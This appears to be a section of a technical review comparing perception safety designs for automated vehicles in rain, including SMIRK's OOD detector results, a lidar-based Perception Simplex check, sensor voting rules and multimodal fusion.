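The clearest evidence of how an OOD detector changes a whole system's errors comes from SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system whose autoencoder can reject a detected pedestrian. In Borg and colleagues' study, engineers who had not developed the network tested it on separate images. The next table shows the results with and without the detector.

| Errors on the independent test images | Network alone | Network and OOD detector |
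|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |

As intended, the detector kept SMIRK well within its limit on false detections, which SMIRK would otherwise have exceeded. But it also rejected 2,762 correctly detected pedestrians, all of them within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. Among images of pedestrians within 50 metres, the share with a missed pedestrian rose from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. This was still below the limit of 7 per cent, so SMIRK did better against its requirements with the detector, even though it missed many more pedestrians.

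Nearly all of the rejected pedestrians were the same simulated man. Over all distances, he accounted for 2,546 of the additional misses, while the other two figures in the test images, a child and a woman, accounted for 203 and 13. A detector that seems acceptable on average can therefore be poor for one kind of person, just as it can be poor in one kind of weather. The problem was hard to see in the developers' own test images, where the detector added only 20 misses within 80 metres.

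The driving tests did not expose the problem. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hardly slowed before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK cut the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In 13 further scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes, it never braked. SMIRK also passed repeats with slightly different positions and speeds.

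Two design choices limit how much of SMIRK could be reused in a car driving in rain. The developers switched off the autoencoder for objects nearer than 10 metres because it was too unreliable at that range. They also gave it only the area around each detected object. When they tried the whole camera image, it worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the shapes were too small to affect the score. A car that has to detect both rain and strange objects would probably need two scores, one for the whole image and one for the area around each object.

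### Computing cost and delay

In their two CARLA studies, Wen and colleagues did not measure how much time, hardware or energy it takes to run several networks. SMIRK's pedestrian recognition, which took a median of 22 milliseconds per image and at most 51.6, gives a rough idea of the delay. If three networks each needed 22 milliseconds and ran one after another on the same processor, the result would take 66 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.9 metres. If they ran in parallel, the car would travel only 0.3 metres, but it would need about three times the computing hardware and energy.

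A voter that needs all three results also has to wait for the slowest network. If each of the three networks is independently late on 1 per cent of frames, at least one is late on about 3 per cent. The voter can avoid most of these delays by accepting two matching results without waiting for the third.

Wen and colleagues suggest saving computing power by running fewer networks or processing fewer frames. But in a system that waits for an alarm to last ten frames, halving the rate from 30 to 15 frames per second adds 4.6 metres to the distance the car travels during the wait. A second or third network adds little delay by comparison.

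### A lidar check with a proof

Engineers can add a simpler method whose limits they can calculate, instead of adding more networks. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) keeps the learned perception system for normal driving and runs a conventional lidar algorithm beside it. If the lidar algorithm detects an obstacle that the network has missed and the car might hit, the safety software takes corrective action.

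The check needs only the distance to the obstacle, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross, so it doesn't have to identify the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues support this choice with four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored the person as a result.

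The algorithm processes one vertical column of laser points at a time, starting with the lowest point. It calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright obstacle. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle. The line from the last point on the road to the lower point on the obstacle has some slope α, and the line between the two points on the obstacle has a slope of 90°. The slope therefore changes first by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. The algorithm must therefore detect the obstacle whatever type of object it is, even a type that has never been photographed.

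The proof also gives a minimum obstacle size. If 64 beams spread evenly over 20°, neighbouring beams are about 22 centimetres apart 40 metres away, so at least two will hit any upright obstacle at least 45 centimetres high. The proof needs a further condition for obstacles hit by only one beam. The researchers extend the result to sloping surfaces, hilly roads and obstacles with a gap beneath them.

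No comparable proof exists for a network that recognises pedestrians. The check also needs little computing power, taking 40 milliseconds on a single processor core to process about 170,000 laser points, but the car must have a lidar.

Rain attacks the proof at its weakest point, which is the assumption that each beam returns from the first solid object it meets. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that rain, fog, smoke and dust can break it. They give a rule of thumb by which the lidar's range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, but no figure for rain. The consequences for speed are easy to estimate. A car that reacts in t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared can stop within range R if

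v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ R.

The table uses half a second, 5 metres per second squared and a clear-weather range of 75 metres.

| Air | Lidar range | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75 m | 90 km/h |
| Haze | 7.5 m | 23 km/h |
| Dense fog | 0.75 m | No guarantee |

The algorithm gives no guarantee in dense fog because it needs at least one laser point on the road in front of the obstacle. In one of the paper's sensor arrangements, the lowest beam of the roof lidar meets the road 6.7 metres away, far beyond the lidar's remaining range in such fog. Extra lidars mounted lower on the car could reduce this gap.

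Even so, a guarantee that holds up to a known range is useful because the car can slow down to match that range. An OOD detector doesn't provide such a range. But the car has to measure the current range correctly, and the proof covers only missed obstacles, not needless braking for spray behind a lorry, which can return laser light as a solid object would.

### When one detection is enough

The affirmative rule counts any single detection, so it suits an operator who can accept more false stops. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) analyse this rule in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h.

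Their design has three modules, each with two camera channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles and all the misses are independent, a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016. With two obstacles or badly degraded images a day, the rate of dangerous misses is

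(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

That is almost 300 times better than the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. If one miss in a hundred had a cause that affects all six channels, these shared misses alone would occur at a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times the tolerable rate. To stay within the limit, the six channels could share only about one miss in 33,000.

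The proposed test for independence is too weak to support such a claim. It checks whether the two channels rely on different pixels when they classify an image. Two channels can rely on different parts of a pedestrian and still both fail when haze removes the contrast. Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms are a common cause of failure. They expect at least one channel to detect an image without visible shapes, or one full of white noise, and to stop the train. Light rain at dusk produces neither kind of image, so this check would miss the pedestrian in the dark coat.

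The calculation covers only cameras, though the researchers suggest adding radar and lidar. The rule works much better with different types of sensor. In the earlier heavy-rain example, a two-out-of-three vote among camera, lidar and radar missed 10 per cent of pedestrians. The same sensors would miss 0.5 per cent if any one detection counted and their misses were independent.

The rule also accepts every phantom object that a single sensor reports. A train can brake for each one with little risk of being hit from behind, but a car on a wet motorway runs a greater risk. The car should therefore slow gently for an object that one sensor reports, and brake hard only when a second sensor confirms it or a collision is close.

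### One model for all the sensors

Voting uses only finished lists of objects, so it cannot combine a faint shape in the camera image with three weak lidar points in the same place. A single multimodal model can do this. Each sensor has its own encoder, which is a set of layers that turns raw data into features. Shared layers then combine the features and produce one list of objects. With suitable training, the model can learn to rely more on lidar at night and more on radar in fog.

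Such a model can keep working in rain when one sensor degrades, if it was trained on rain and missing sensor data. Venkatachalam and colleagues found a similar benefit in artificial fog when they adjusted the contributions of a camera and a lidar to suit each scene. The model also does not require running three complete networks, although it still needs an encoder for each sensor.

The shared layers are its weakness. An error there affects the list the planner receives, and there is no second list to check it against. Developers can't prove that the layers will use a correct radar signal when the camera features are misleading. They can recover some redundancy by giving each encoder its own small output that lists objects from that sensor alone. A conventional monitor can then compare these lists with the combined one and treat any object that is in the radar list but missing from the combined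 list as a reason to slow down.

### The designs compared

| Design | In rain | Main cost | What developers can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar camera networks with a vote | All three can fail together through a wet lens or low contrast. | About three times the computing of one network | The voter applies its rule correctly. |
| Clausthal's monitors with a lidar fallback | No published test. Rain can also degrade the lidar. | Several models, a lidar and the conventional software | The switching logic, but not that an alarm will come |
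| Lidar check beside the network | The guarantee shrinks with the lidar's range. | A lidar and one processor core | The algorithm detects obstacles above a known size, if the beams return. |
| Different sensors, any one detection counts | Works if one sensor still finds the object. | More sensors and many more phantoms | No single sensor's miss can hide an object. |
| One multimodal model | Depends on rain and sensor failures in the training data. | Several sensors and encoders, but one set of shared layers | Little about the objects it will detect |

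All of these designs still need the OOD detector. The lidar check can't detect that a sign is unreadable, and a multimodal model can be as confident about an unfamiliar scene as any other network. An OOD detector can also warn about the weather before a pedestrian comes into view, which none of the object lists can do.

### Three similar camera networks: for and against

The case for three similar camera networks is mainly practical. The car needs no new sensors, and because the networks share one viewpoint, the voter can match their boxes without converting positions. The vote corrects errors that only one network makes. In the CARLA runs with one damaged network, it also protected against corrupted weights. That protection depends on running the networks on separate hardware. Disagreement between the networks also gives the planner a useful warning without adding anything to the system.

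The argument against this architecture is that its networks tend to share the most dangerous errors. Suppose a camera network misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in some condition, and the car stops if either of two networks detects one. If the second network uses the same camera and has the same miss rate, and the errors have a correlation of 0.7, both miss 7.3 per cent. If the second network instead uses a lidar, with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.3, both miss 3.7 per cent. Adding the lidar network removes more than twice as many misses as adding the second camera network, and a third camera network would probably remove even fewer.

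Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single network, as it was in Nagao and Machida's tests of three-network groups. A developer with a fixed computing budget might therefore do better with one larger camera network, a lidar check and a detector trained on rain.

Three networks remain reasonable where the main concern is hardware faults, or where a manufacturer has no room for a lidar. Even then, the networks should come from different model families, learn from different images and use cameras behind different parts of the windscreen. A fair comparison would be to drive the best single network and the voting system through the same rain, with no artificial damage, and count collisions and needless stops. Neither CARLA study reports such a test.
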